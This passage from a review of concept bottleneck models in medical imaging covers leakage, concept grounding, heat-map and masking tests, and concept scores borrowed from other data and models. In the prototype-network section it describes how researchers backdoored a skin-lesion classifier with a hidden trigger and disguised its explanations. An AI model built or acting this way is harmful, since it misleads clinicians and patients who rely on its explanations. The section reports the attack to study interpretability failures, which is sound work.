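Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

The first premise is well supported. Even when language models propose the concepts, the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. The second premise rests on user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. It is weaker for a hospital that wants a concept-based model so that clinicians can check its reasoning, because if accuracy always came first, the hospital could use an opaque network.

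The third premise depends on Espinosa Zarlenga's broad definition of leakage, which includes side channels. Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as accuracy beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts, but they exempt side channels, which they accept can legitimately take a model past that limit. So the premise shows that an accurate model needs another source of information, but not that the information has to be hidden in a score labelled "grade".

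(The paper's printed condition for leakage between concepts, $I(\hat{C}_i; C_i) > I(C_i; C_i)$, can't hold, because nothing can carry more information about a concept than the concept itself. The condition presumably should compare information about a different concept, $C_j$.)

### Sufficiency and localisation

The fourth premise requires each concept's representation to consist of a *concept-aligned* part, $\bar{C}_i$, which a correction overwrites, and a *residual*, $R_i$, which the correction leaves unchanged. Leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions.

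*Sufficiency* requires the residuals, taken together as $R$, to contain everything the image shows about the diagnosis beyond the true concepts:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

In the biopsy example, the residual would have to include the clue from the blood vessels.

*Localisation* requires what a concept says about the diagnosis to stay in the part that a correction changes:

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

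where $-i$ means "all the other concepts". Suppose that metastasis always left a visible sign in the biopsy and that the residual simply stored the final treatment decision. Sufficiency would hold, but the grade score would add nothing to the residual, whereas the true grade carries 0.61 bits about treatment. Correcting the grade would then have no useful effect.

These conditions don't justify the grade score of 0.4. That score has no residual, so correcting it erases the clue along with the grade. The defence works best for models that keep the extra information separate from the named score.

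To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{int} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

During training, the software replaces every concept score with its true value, leaves the residual unchanged, and penalises errors in the resulting diagnosis. In the biopsy example, this replacement removes any clue hidden in the grade score, so the model can reduce the penalty only by putting the clue in the residual.

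The proof that this loss promotes sufficiency is short. With the true concepts in place, the lowest possible loss is the uncertainty that remains about the diagnosis:

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The data determine $H(Y \mid C)$, so the encoder can lower the loss only by raising $I(Y; R \mid C)$, as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that the head is flexible enough and that corrections do not change the residual.

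The case for localisation is less rigorous. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using a true concept where the software supplies it is simpler than encoding the same information elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, the software overwrote 22 neurons of an ordinary network with true concept values to compute the new loss. Although the network received no training to predict concepts, those neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81.

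### The bird experiment

Espinosa Zarlenga's main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model had a linear head, the additional loss, and 500 unnamed activations alongside the 22 concept scores. The comparison model was an independently trained bottleneck with the same 22 concepts and no unnamed activations.

| | Leaky model | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
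| Concept AUROC | 0.9365 | 0.9390 |

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two heads. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. Without the additional loss, the leaky model shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the non-leaky one does.

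The accuracy gap is large, but missing concepts may not explain all of it. Parisini and colleagues trained a flexible head on the true concepts in a version of the bird data also cut to 22 concepts, and it classified 83.6% of the birds correctly. The non-leaky model's 47.61% accuracy is therefore probably also due to errors in detecting the concepts and the limits of its linear head. A better encoder might close part of the gap without leakage.

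The overlap in weights is weak evidence that the two models reason alike. Suppose five named concepts have weights of 2 and the 500 unnamed activations have weights of 0.1. If every value is 1, the unnamed activations contribute 50 points and the named concepts only 10, even though the named concepts have the five largest weights. A more direct test would switch off the unnamed activations and count how many predictions change, but the paper doesn't report one.

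None of these figures comes from clinical data. The paper's other experiments used animals, everyday objects and scenes. In the scene experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed activations during training to discourage the models from memorising the images. Memorisation is also a concern with small medical datasets.

### Where the two sides differ

The two sides disagree about whether a partial explanation is good enough. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that it is, since experts also explain their decisions only partially. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions if its concept list is incomplete.

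That last claim confuses faithfulness to the disease with faithfulness to the model's computation. The grade-only model is wrong about 20% of low-grade patients, but "low grade, therefore no drug" fully explains its recommendation, at least from the concept score onwards. Its explanation leaves out part of the disease but none of the head's computation. The leaky model is right more often, but its explanation leaves out part of the computation. A clinician who knows that the first model uses only grade can look for metastases herself, but she can't tell whether the leaky model's recommendation already reflects them.

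They also disagree about what the usual measures show. Concept accuracy, response to corrections and the head's weights all look good for the leaky bird model. Espinosa Zarlenga says that claims of lost interpretability are unfalsifiable unless critics specify what they would measure. This is a fair objection to vague claims, but Parisini and colleagues point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak heavily, so good results on these measures don't establish that its explanations are faithful.

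Shortcuts, such as the film markers that the COVID-19 networks used, are a further problem, especially in medicine. Espinosa Zarlenga sets them aside as a general problem of deep learning, but sufficiency requires the residual to contain everything in the image that predicts the diagnosis, including shortcuts. If most patients with metastases came from a hospital that stained its slides darker, a residual that omitted the darkness of the stain could fail the sufficiency condition. Leakage can therefore count as benign and still make the model unsafe at another hospital.

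### Benign leakage can still make corrections harmful

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledged that benign leakage alone doesn't guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on how the head uses the information. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga and a co-author of the opposing paper, have since shown that corrections can go badly wrong.

Their proof uses a residual that can be interpreted only together with the predicted concept. To adapt it to the biopsy example, suppose a model predicts a severity score in which high grade counts for 1 point and metastasis for 3. Half the patients have high grade and, independently, half have metastasis. The residual records only whether the predicted grade and the metastasis status match (both present or both absent) or differ. The head computes the metastasis status from the predicted grade and the residual.

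For example, a patient has a low-grade tumour, no metastasis and a true severity of 0. The encoder wrongly predicts high grade, so the residual records "differ". From these two values, the head correctly infers that there is no metastasis and predicts a severity of 1. A pathologist then corrects the grade to low, but the residual still records "differ", which now implies metastasis. The predicted severity rises to 3, so the pathologist's accurate correction triples the error.

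If the encoder gets 1% of grades wrong, correcting those grades raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 0.09. Localisation holds exactly in this model, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1. Giving metastasis more points can make the harm arbitrarily large without changing localisation or the sufficiency shortfall.

Training may never produce exactly this arrangement, but milder harm appeared in bird models trained on 80 lists of 50 concepts. With Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but 91.2% of the sampled sequences of corrections made the model worse partway through than it was with no corrections. A second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error, reduced this to 51.4% and left species accuracy at about 78%. Harm was also greater when the list omitted more of the relevant information. Clinicians will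 usually correct only a few findings, so the results partway through matter more than the result of correcting everything.

### What side channels disclose and conceal

A separate side channel at least lets a developer display how much the unnamed information contributed. Suppose the biopsy model keeps the blood-vessel clue out of its grade score and puts it in a side channel, with a total of 4 × grade + 3 × clue − 2. For a low-grade patient with the clue, the total is 1 and the probability of needing the drug is about 0.73. The screen could show "grade: 0 points; unnamed information: 3 points". Unlike the leaky score of 0.4, this would show the pathologist that grade wasn't the reason for the recommendation, and she could order a scan.

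She still couldn't tell from the display what the unnamed information was, because three points from tumour cells in blood vessels would look the same as three points from a dark stain.

Debot and Marra separate two properties that this example combines. A model has *functional interpretability* if people can follow the step from its inputs to its prediction, and *representation interpretability* if the prediction uses only inputs that people can understand. A linear head that takes its answer entirely from one unnamed neuron already containing the diagnosis has only functional interpretability, because people can follow its arithmetic but learn nothing about the patient from it.

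To measure how much a model relies on its side channel, Debot and Marra replace the channel's output with values that don't depend on the image. Their *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of predictions that stay the same. In the biopsy example, switching off the clue changes the recommendation for 19 of every 100 low-grade patients and for no high-grade patients, so the score is 90.5%. The score is this high even though every low-grade patient who gets the drug gets it because of the side channel. A hospital would therefore need the score for each group of patients as well as the average.

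When Debot and Marra trained models only for accuracy, the models relied heavily on their side channels even where the concepts were sufficient, as in adding two handwritten digits with the digits as the concepts. They reduced this reliance by penalising changes in the prediction when the side channel was off, sometimes with very little loss of accuracy. In a model that predicted whether celebrities in photographs looked young, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed neurons without the penalty. With it, the largest weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

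Even with a complete concept list, a linear head may need the side channel to supply combinations of findings that the head can't represent itself. On the digit task, models with simple heads were accurate when they depended on the side channel and very inaccurate when they didn't.

### Extending the list

Parisini and colleagues argue that a side channel that dominates the prediction turns the model back into an ordinary network. They conclude that a task is not suited to a concept-based approach with a given dataset if the concepts are insufficient and no more annotations are available. However, they say small amounts of leakage may be acceptable in some uses if the model relies mainly on its concepts.

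Before adding concepts, a developer has to find out what is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for contradictions between the listed concepts and patterns that another network finds without labels. They measure how closely each pair is aligned, from −1 to 1, giving more weight to features that affect the prediction. Suppose two listed concepts have an alignment of −0.5 with each other, but each has an alignment of −0.6 with the same unnamed pattern. Two concepts that both oppose a third would normally have a positive alignment, so the signs conflict. This suggests that the pattern represents something missing from the list.

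In 50 simulations, the measure was higher when such a conflict was built in, while a version that ignored the prediction task did not distinguish the two cases. In tests on text and images, adding the missing concept also changed how the model represented the concepts it already had, so an incomplete list can distort the model's representation of the concepts on it.

The method can only point to a pattern. In the biopsy example, a pathologist would still have to recognise it as tumour cells in blood vessels, rather than a difference in staining, and someone would have to label it across the training set. Once it was on the concept list, the pathologist could check it under the microscope like any other finding.

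## Whether a concept score depends on the clinical finding

A pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) usually appears on an upright X-ray as a white area at the base of the lung that fills the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs. Premise 3 requires a score labelled "pleural effusion" to depend on signs like these in the patient's own image. This dependence is the score's *grounding*.

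An encoder can score effusions correctly without relying on the fluid itself. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and an effusion, so the outline of the heart helps predict the fluid. Doctors drain large effusions through a tube, and the tube shows up on the X-ray. Patients too ill to stand have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, and those images look different from others. An encoder can learn to use any of these clues.

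### What concept accuracy leaves open

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 patients, 300 have an effusion. One encoder bases its score on the fluid itself and detects 270 of the 300 effusions, with 70 false alarms among the other 700 patients. A second encoder relies on the presence of a chest tube, the heart and the look of a portable X-ray, and gets the same totals. Both are 90% accurate, but they fail on different patients. The second tends to miss a patient who walks in with a first effusion and no tube, and gives a high score to a patient whose tube has already drained the fluid.

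Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a general version of this argument. Take $s$ rules of the form "if the heart is enlarged, there is probably an effusion". Suppose each rule is right at least $1-\alpha$ of the time and applies to at least a share $\beta$ of patients. An encoder that uses only the other findings can then achieve an error rate of

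$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.4$ and six rules, the error is at most $0.05 + 0.6^6 \approx 0.10$. The second term is the chance that no rule applies, assuming that the other findings occur independently. Findings in the same chest are seldom independent, but a single close correlation is enough for an encoder to score a finding without detecting it. If two findings agree in 95% of patients, an encoder that detects only the first can score the second with 95% accuracy.

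Accuracy is even less informative for rare findings. If a tenth of patients have a finding, an encoder that always outputs "absent" is 90% accurate without using the image. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on patients with the finding and its accuracy on patients without it, is 50%.

In the lung-nodule study by Ali and colleagues, radiologists had classified each nodule's calcification as absent or as one of five patterns. On 158 test nodules, the model's accuracy for calcification was 89.87%, but its balanced accuracy, the average success rate across categories, was 44.93%. Only four of the six categories occurred in the test set, so always giving the most common answer would have produced a balanced accuracy of 25%. The model did better than that, and its Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.713. The rare categories still matter clinically, because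 some patterns, such as popcorn calcification, suggest that a nodule is benign. For another concept, internal structure, accuracy was 100%, but every test nodule belonged to the same category.

Better concept scores would hardly have changed this model's diagnoses. Ali and colleagues replaced the concept scores with zeros, average values, another patient's scores, and the radiologists' ratings. No diagnosis changed, because the side channel dominated the output. A hospital that saw only the 89.87% figure would learn little about whether the model recognised calcification, and nothing about whether it used that finding in its diagnosis.

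### Where heat maps place the evidence

The most direct way to look for the part of an image that a concept score depends on is to make a heat map (saliency map) for it. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found that, in bird images, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg.

Furby and colleagues suspected that the labels in the bird dataset were part of the problem. Those labels are per class, with one list for each species, so they include the tail even for images where it is outside the frame. In 2024 they compared per-class labels with per-image labels, first on artificial pictures of playing cards. Each picture showed three cards, the concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand.

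With per-image labels, the encoder's training images showed cards in many combinations. For most concepts, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance (the part of the heat map that raises the score) fell on the correct card. For an ordinary network without concept training, the share was about 30% to 40%, close to the third expected by chance.

With per-class labels, the maps for most concepts highlighted the wrong cards. For instance, the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts always appeared together as a straight flush, so the encoder had no way to learn which picture belonged to which name. The 4 of clubs appeared in several different hands, and its map was correct. Concept accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was 99.99% with per-class labels, slightly higher than in either per-image version.

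Furby and colleagues then trained models on the CheXpert X-rays, using 13 observations as concepts, such as pleural effusion and support devices. They compared the heat maps with regions that two radiologists had outlined. Even for the finding with the best-placed heat maps, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outlined region on average. Negative relevance fell inside the regions about as often.

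They also built per-class versions of CheXpert from the most common combinations of three, four and five findings. In those models, the maps for all the findings present in an image highlighted nearly the same areas. With per-image labels, the maps differed from one finding to the next. For some findings, such as lung opacity, the per-class model had more relevance inside the outline, probably because the area its maps shared happened to overlap the lung.

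The 40% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image each outline covered. If an outline covered 35% of the film, about 35% of a random map would fall inside it, so 40% would be only slightly above chance, whereas 40% inside a tiny outline would be far above it. The difference between the two kinds of labels is stronger evidence, because it comes from comparing maps made in the same way.

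They recommend training on accurate labels with many different combinations of concepts. Shuffling cards produces such combinations, but a hospital can't rearrange its patients' findings. To separate fluid from an enlarged heart, it has to find enough patients with only one of them.

A poor map may also result from the mapping method. Ali and colleagues tested this for Grad-CAM maps of their model's diagnoses, using 64 nodules. They divided each scan into 512 small blocks, ranked the blocks by importance on the map, and blurred them in that order. If the map is faithful, this should change the prediction faster than blurring blocks at random, but it did not. When they restored the blocks in order of importance, the map did worse than random ordering.

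The maps did depend on the network, because when Ali and colleagues completely randomised its image encoder, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (−0.011). So a map can depend on the model's weights and still fail to locate what the prediction depends on. Furby and colleagues used a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, on the X-rays. They had made the card maps with a different technique, so their success with the cards doesn't show whether Guided Grad-CAM was reliable on the X-rays.

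### Hiding or changing part of the image

Instead of using heat maps, testers can change the image and see how the concept score responds. Raman and colleagues define a concept's *local region* as the smallest part of the image that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. A grounded score should respond to changes inside this region but not outside it. They tested this in three ways.

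The first test alters the image outside the region to find the change that moves the score most. Raman and colleagues used images of triangles and squares in which each shape was independent of the others. All the encoders identified the shapes perfectly, yet changes elsewhere in the image moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in encoders with seven layers. Neither stopping training early nor training on such altered images solved the problem without reducing accuracy.

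The second test measured the largest score differences between unaltered images with the same true concept. Scores were more consistent when training included more combinations of concepts, which supports the advice from the card experiment. With half of the available combinations in training, the largest differences averaged 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. However, this test can penalise reasonable behaviour, because a well-grounded encoder might score a large effusion and a barely visible one differently even though they have the same label.

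The third test hides either the concept's own region or an unrelated concept's region. The table shows the average change in the concept score and, where available, results from the first test.

| Images and model | Worst change outside the region | Own region hidden | Other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, standard bottleneck | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, concept embedding | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
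| Birds, standard bottleneck | not tested | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes, standard bottleneck | not tested | 0.144 | 0.095 |

In bird photographs, hiding the part that a concept describes changed the concept's score hardly more than hiding another part. In one photograph, the score for tail colour persisted when the tail was hidden, presumably because the encoder could predict the colour from the rest of the bird. Similarly, if a chest X-ray encoder predicts fluid from the heart, its score for fluid would persist when the fluid is hidden.

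The tests can disagree, as the shape results show. The standard model failed the first test completely but did very well on the third. If squares and triangles are equally common, an encoder that loses all information about a shape will change its score by 0.5 on average, which is exactly how much the standard model's score changed. The concept embedding model did better on the first test, which Raman and colleagues count as progress, but its scores changed almost as much when they hid the wrong shape. The first test shows that a carefully designed disturbance can mislead an encoder. That matters for security, but it is weak evidence about what the encoder uses in ordinary images.

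Hiding a region creates its own problem, because the encoder was not trained on images with holes in them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) shows a photograph of a hummingbird with the parts relevant to several concepts covered. The scores for some of those concepts went up, and two of the four displayed concepts became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly. This is a single illustrative photograph, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The rise could mean that the scores never depended on those parts, or that the encoder responded to the covering itself.

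The colour of the patch used to cover part of a chest X-ray could determine whether an encoder passes or fails the test. Air appears dark and fluid appears white, so a black patch over an effusion looks more like air, and a white patch over a healthy lung looks more like fluid.

Huang and colleagues also covered the background and left the bird visible. Concept accuracy in a standard bottleneck fell only from 90.8% to 85.3%, while species accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.0%. Results for animals and faces were similar, although each figure comes from a single training run. Any one bird lacks most of the listed attributes, so average concept accuracy can stay high even when the model mispredicts the few attributes that identify the species. The unnatural images may again account for part of the fall.

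### A test on retinal photographs

Most of these experiments used birds, shapes and household objects. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) applied a masking test to 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public collections. They divided each photograph into about seven areas and made 50 versions with different combinations of areas blacked out. For three concepts (lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc), they measured how closely the change in each concept's score followed the amount of relevant evidence hidden.

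They tested MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a general vision-language model. Both systems detect concepts, but neither was a bottleneck model making a diagnosis. The ranges below cover the average correlations in the four collections.

| Concept | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
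| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Neither system was better for every concept, so a developer can't test one finding and assume the rest are equally well grounded. Many of the correlations, including most of those for MedSAM, were also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The strong result for vessels may reflect how much of the photograph was blacked out, rather than the loss of vessels in particular. Vessels run across much of the retina, so blacking out almost any large area hides some of them. If the vision-language model's confidence fell as more of the photograph turned black, its vessel score would also fall as more vessels were hidden, even if the score didn't depend on them specifically. Comparing each result with the effect of hiding an equal area without vessels would help separate the two explanations.

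Mollapour and colleagues also tested directly for sensitivity to irrelevant marks by adding a date or an NHS logo to the photographs. They measured the overlap between the explanations before and after, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For MedSAM's vessels, the overlap after adding the logo was only 0.25 to 0.43, although the vessels had not changed. For the optic disc, it was above 0.9 in three collections but 0.45 in the fourth. A similar test of an effusion score could add or remove the marks of a portable machine, but none of the studies described here did this.

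### Findings without a single location

All of these tests need someone to decide which part of the image counts as evidence. Raman and colleagues leave out concepts that involve the whole image, because nothing would lie outside the local region and every encoder would pass automatically. In medicine, the same rule would exclude findings such as overinflated lungs or a haze spread through both lungs.

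Even a finding with a clear location may have evidence elsewhere. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so a well-grounded encoder has to use the ribs as well as the heart. In the comparison by Furby and colleagues, any relevance on the ribs would fall outside the outline and lower the result. A large effusion can also push the heart and windpipe towards the other side of the chest, so a legitimate sign of the fluid can appear some distance from it.

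For clinical use, radiologists would therefore need to mark all the evidence they accept for a finding, rather than just its outline. They would also have to decide difficult cases, such as whether to mark an enlarged heart for effusion. An enlarged heart makes an effusion more likely, and a radiologist may reasonably look harder for fluid because of it, but it isn't evidence that the fluid is there. If the encoder already counts it towards the effusion score, the head may count it twice, through that score and through the score for an enlarged heart.

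### Teaching the encoder where to look

If labels alone don't tell the encoder what to use, developers can add marked regions to the training data. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, describe a model that does this. It divides the image into a grid and computes the evidence $e_c(p)$ for concept $c$ in each cell $p$. The concept score is the average over all $N$ cells:

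$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p e_c(p).$$

Three extra training terms use the marked regions. The first links the appearance of each region to the right concept. The second rewards evidence inside the region and penalises evidence outside it. The third disturbs the marked region and, separately, other parts of the same object, and penalises the model unless disturbing the marked region lowers the score more. The model needs the marks only during training.

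To test the result, Yan and colleagues put a 90-by-90-pixel window around the highest point of each concept's heat map and counted a hit if the window touched the correct region. This test is generous because the window covers about a sixth of the image. Removing all three terms lowered the hit rate by 35.1 to 80.6 percentage points across six datasets but hardly changed concept prediction. On birds, the hit rate fell from 98.4% to 17.8%, while the measure of concept prediction rose from 32.0 to 32.8. This is the clearest evidence so far in this section that two models can predict concepts equally well but differ greatly in where their evidence lies.

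A high hit rate after this training is partly built-in compliance, because the training rewarded maps for falling inside the marks. Yan and colleagues also note that the features at one place in a network can contain information from elsewhere in the image. A map could therefore peak over the effusion even if the value there came from the tube.

Their removal test checks for this. When they dropped only the third training term, the hit rate stayed within about one point of the full model's on every dataset. Hiding the correct region then lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.84 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.20 to 3.26 for the full model. Hiding a comparison region lowered it by at most 0.21, with or without the term. The maps were about as accurate without the third term, but the scores usually depended much less on the content of the correct region. Yan and colleagues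 hid regions differently in testing than in training, which makes the result more convincing. However, even the full model's dependence was weak on the dataset with the smallest drop.

Marking regions takes a lot of work, but marking 5% of the training images raised the hit rate by 28.9 to 64.6 points over the same model without marks. For CheXpert, 5% would still require marking about 11,000 X-rays. None of the six datasets was medical, and most of their concepts were parts of objects, which are easier to outline than a haze in the lungs.

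### Prototype networks

A prototype network seems to avoid the problem because it shows its evidence, the training patches that the new image resembles. Such a network is grounded if the resemblance it measures is the same one a doctor sees.

The network measures resemblance between lists of numbers. In ProtoViT, for example, a prototype consists of up to four vectors $\theta^k$, and the network compares them with vectors $z^k$ from the new image by adding up their cosine similarities:

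$$S = \sum_k \frac{\theta^k \cdot z^k}{\lVert\theta^k\rVert\,\lVert z^k\rVert}.$$

A perfect match across four vectors scores 4. Near the end of training, the software replaces each prototype with the vectors of the closest patch in the training images, so that each prototype can be shown as a picture. Two patches can have similar vectors without looking alike to a person.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025) exploited this gap in *Birds look like cars*. They took a ProtoViT that classified bird species and chose its prototype pictures from photographs of cars. The resulting network identified birds with 85% accuracy but explained its answers by the birds' similarity to parts of cars. These explanations are absurd, but the network's accuracy does not reveal that. Baniecki and Biecek add that such a substitution can be hard to notice when the patches are small. People also tend to see a likeness that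 an explanation has led them to expect.

Their medical example is PIP-Net, another prototype network, which they trained to recognise malignant skin lesions with 85% accuracy. They added a backdoor by training the network to change its answer from benign to malignant whenever a small trigger appeared in the image. In the simplest version, one of the prototypes highlighted the trigger, so a careful reader could spot it. In a disguised version, the network gave the malignant diagnosis but displayed its explanation for the image without the trigger. A third version also changed the explanation so that it highlighted something other than the trigger.

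These attacks require control over training, so they don't show that prototypes normally hide what a network used. An accidental shortcut, such as a ruler beside the lesion, is closer to the simplest version of the attack, and a prototype might well reveal it. But the other two versions show that a dermatologist can't confirm what a network used just by checking that the displayed patches look sensible.

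Some evidence also comes from networks that nobody attacked. Yan and colleagues tested ProtoCBM, which scores named concepts by comparing image patches with prototypes. It classified bird species with 85.6% accuracy, but only 27.6% of its heat-map windows touched the right part of the bird. A standard bottleneck with sequential training was less accurate, at 79.7%, but 56.2% of its windows touched the right part. Basing scores on local patches did not make them better grounded, at least by this measure.

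The mammography network that Grote discusses was trained on mammograms with the margins marked. To test whether its similarity scores depend on the margin, developers could obscure the margin in a new mammogram, separately obscure an equally large area elsewhere in the breast, and compare how far the scores fall.

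## Concept scores borrowed from other data and models

The standard version of HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin-lesion photographs, includes diagnoses but doesn't record findings such as a blue-white veil. A developer who wants to build a concept bottleneck for it can train a model to recognize the findings on another, annotated collection, or use a vision-language model to estimate which ones are present. Either way, the scores are labeled with clinical terms, but no expert has compared them with the HAM10000 photographs.

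### Two sources of labels

Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the first route, learning eight findings from Derm7pt and applying them to HAM10000. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does the same with twelve findings and uses the scores to distinguish seven types of lesion.

The second route relies on models such as CLIP, which turn images and phrases into vectors in a shared space. If $e_V(x)$ is the vector for the photograph and $e_T(t_k)$ the vector for the phrase "blue-white veil", the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

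$$\tilde{c}_k(x) = \frac{e_V(x)\cdot e_T(t_k)}{\lVert e_V(x)\rVert\,\lVert e_T(t_k)\rVert}.$$

A *label-free* model trains its encoder to reproduce these machine-made scores. Other developers use Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase, or ask a vision-language model a yes-or-no question. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used CLIP labels only for everyday images and warned that CLIP was less reliable for specialised concepts such as blue-white veils.

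Developers usually judge the resulting models by the accuracy of their final predictions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why that accuracy is poor evidence that each score measures the concept it is named after.

### Accurate diagnoses from random scores

Suppose a trained network represents each lesion internally by two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and computes its melanoma total as $3a_1 + 2a_2$. A developer adds two concept scores with arbitrary weights:

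$$\text{veil} = 2a_1 + a_2, \qquad \text{streaks} = a_1 + a_2.$$

Neither score has anything to do with veils or streaks. But two equations are enough to recover two unknowns: $a_1$ is veil − streaks, and $a_2$ is 2 × streaks − veil. Substituting these into the network's total gives

$$3a_1 + 2a_2 = \text{veil} + \text{streaks}.$$

A head that gives each score a weight of 1 therefore reproduces all of the network's diagnoses. A dermatologist would probably approve of the weights too, since both findings are evidence of melanoma.

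Real networks use hundreds or thousands of internal numbers, but these tend to vary together. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that the $d$ numbers in the vector $a$ vary in only $m$ independent directions, so that $a = Uz$, where $z$ holds $m$ coordinates and $U$ converts them into the full vector. The $K$ concept scores are $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a random matrix and $\sigma$ is a function that can be reversed. If $K$ is at least $m$, the head can recover the internal representation exactly:

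$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\sigma^{-1}(c).$$

From right to left, the formula reverses $\sigma$, solves for the $m$ coordinates with a pseudoinverse (marked by the dagger), and converts them back into $a$. The head can then apply the network's original weights. A purely linear head can do this only if $\sigma$ leaves the scores unchanged, as in the lesion example.

The number of concepts has to reach $m$, which can be much smaller than $d$. If a network's 2,048 internal numbers vary in only 100 directions, 100 random concepts are enough. Representations in real networks probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat one. For curved surfaces, a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that enough random scores approximately preserve the distances between images. The number required grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. The head may then have to be more flexible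 to use the scores.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random scores on photographs of everyday objects and birds, and on synthetic shapes. They froze the network and the scores and trained only a linear head. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of the original network, and a decoder recovered the network's internal representation with decreasing error. Models with meaningful concept lists did only slightly better than models with the same number of random concepts.

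### Roman law and random letters

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced relevant concept lists with words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and with random strings of letters. They reported two measurements.

The first concerns whether a few concepts stand out for each image, not accuracy. For each image, they took the 100 concepts that a vision-language model matched most strongly, converted the match scores into shares that add up to 1, and computed the entropy of those shares. Entropy is low when a few concepts match much better than the rest, and reaches its maximum of about 4.61 when all 100 match equally well.

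| Concept list | 100 object classes | Birds | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |

Relevant lists scored lowest in every column, though the difference was small for birds, whose list consisted of human-labelled attributes. The measure can't show whether the concepts that stand out are the right ones.

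The second measurement was accuracy at identifying 100 object classes. With a linear encoder and a linear head, models scored above 85% even when their "concepts" were random strings or Roman-law terms. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the head can undo whatever the encoder did. When Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the encoder, using random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so a model can still score well with meaningless concepts, even though the choice of concepts now affects accuracy.

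*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) found a similar result when it compared image descriptions written by a language model with random words and characters. Average accuracy was 58.56% with the descriptions and 58.57% with the random words and characters.

### Would random concepts work for skin lesions?

All of these experiments used natural or synthetic images. The same algebra applies to X-rays and skin lesions, but medical concept lists are often short. Suppose a skin network's representation varies equally in 30 directions. Eight random scores would capture on average 8/30, or 27%, of the variation in its melanoma total, which is too little to reproduce its diagnoses reliably. However, a network trained to detect melanoma probably varies most in the directions that separate melanomas from other lesions, and random scores would then capture more of the variation in that total.

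The closest medical evidence is indirect. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' HAM10000 model, the weights made clinical sense. Veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks counted towards malignancy, while typical networks, regular streaks and regular dots counted against it. If the sign of each weight were random, all six would be right once in 64 attempts. But the direction for "veil" came from comparing lesions with and without veils, and lesions with veils are more often melanomas, so a direction that captured a general resemblance to melanoma would also get a positive weight.

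To separate these explanations, the developer could learn a control direction from two groups of images with the same mix of diagnoses as the veil and no-veil groups, but chosen without regard to veils. If the model gave that direction a similar weight, the weight on "veil" would be weak evidence that the model relies on veils. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) uses a simpler control, comparing the real concept directions with ones learned from randomly assigned labels. None of the medical studies described here compares a whole model's diagnoses with those of the same model given random concepts.

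### Perfect predictions from wrong concepts

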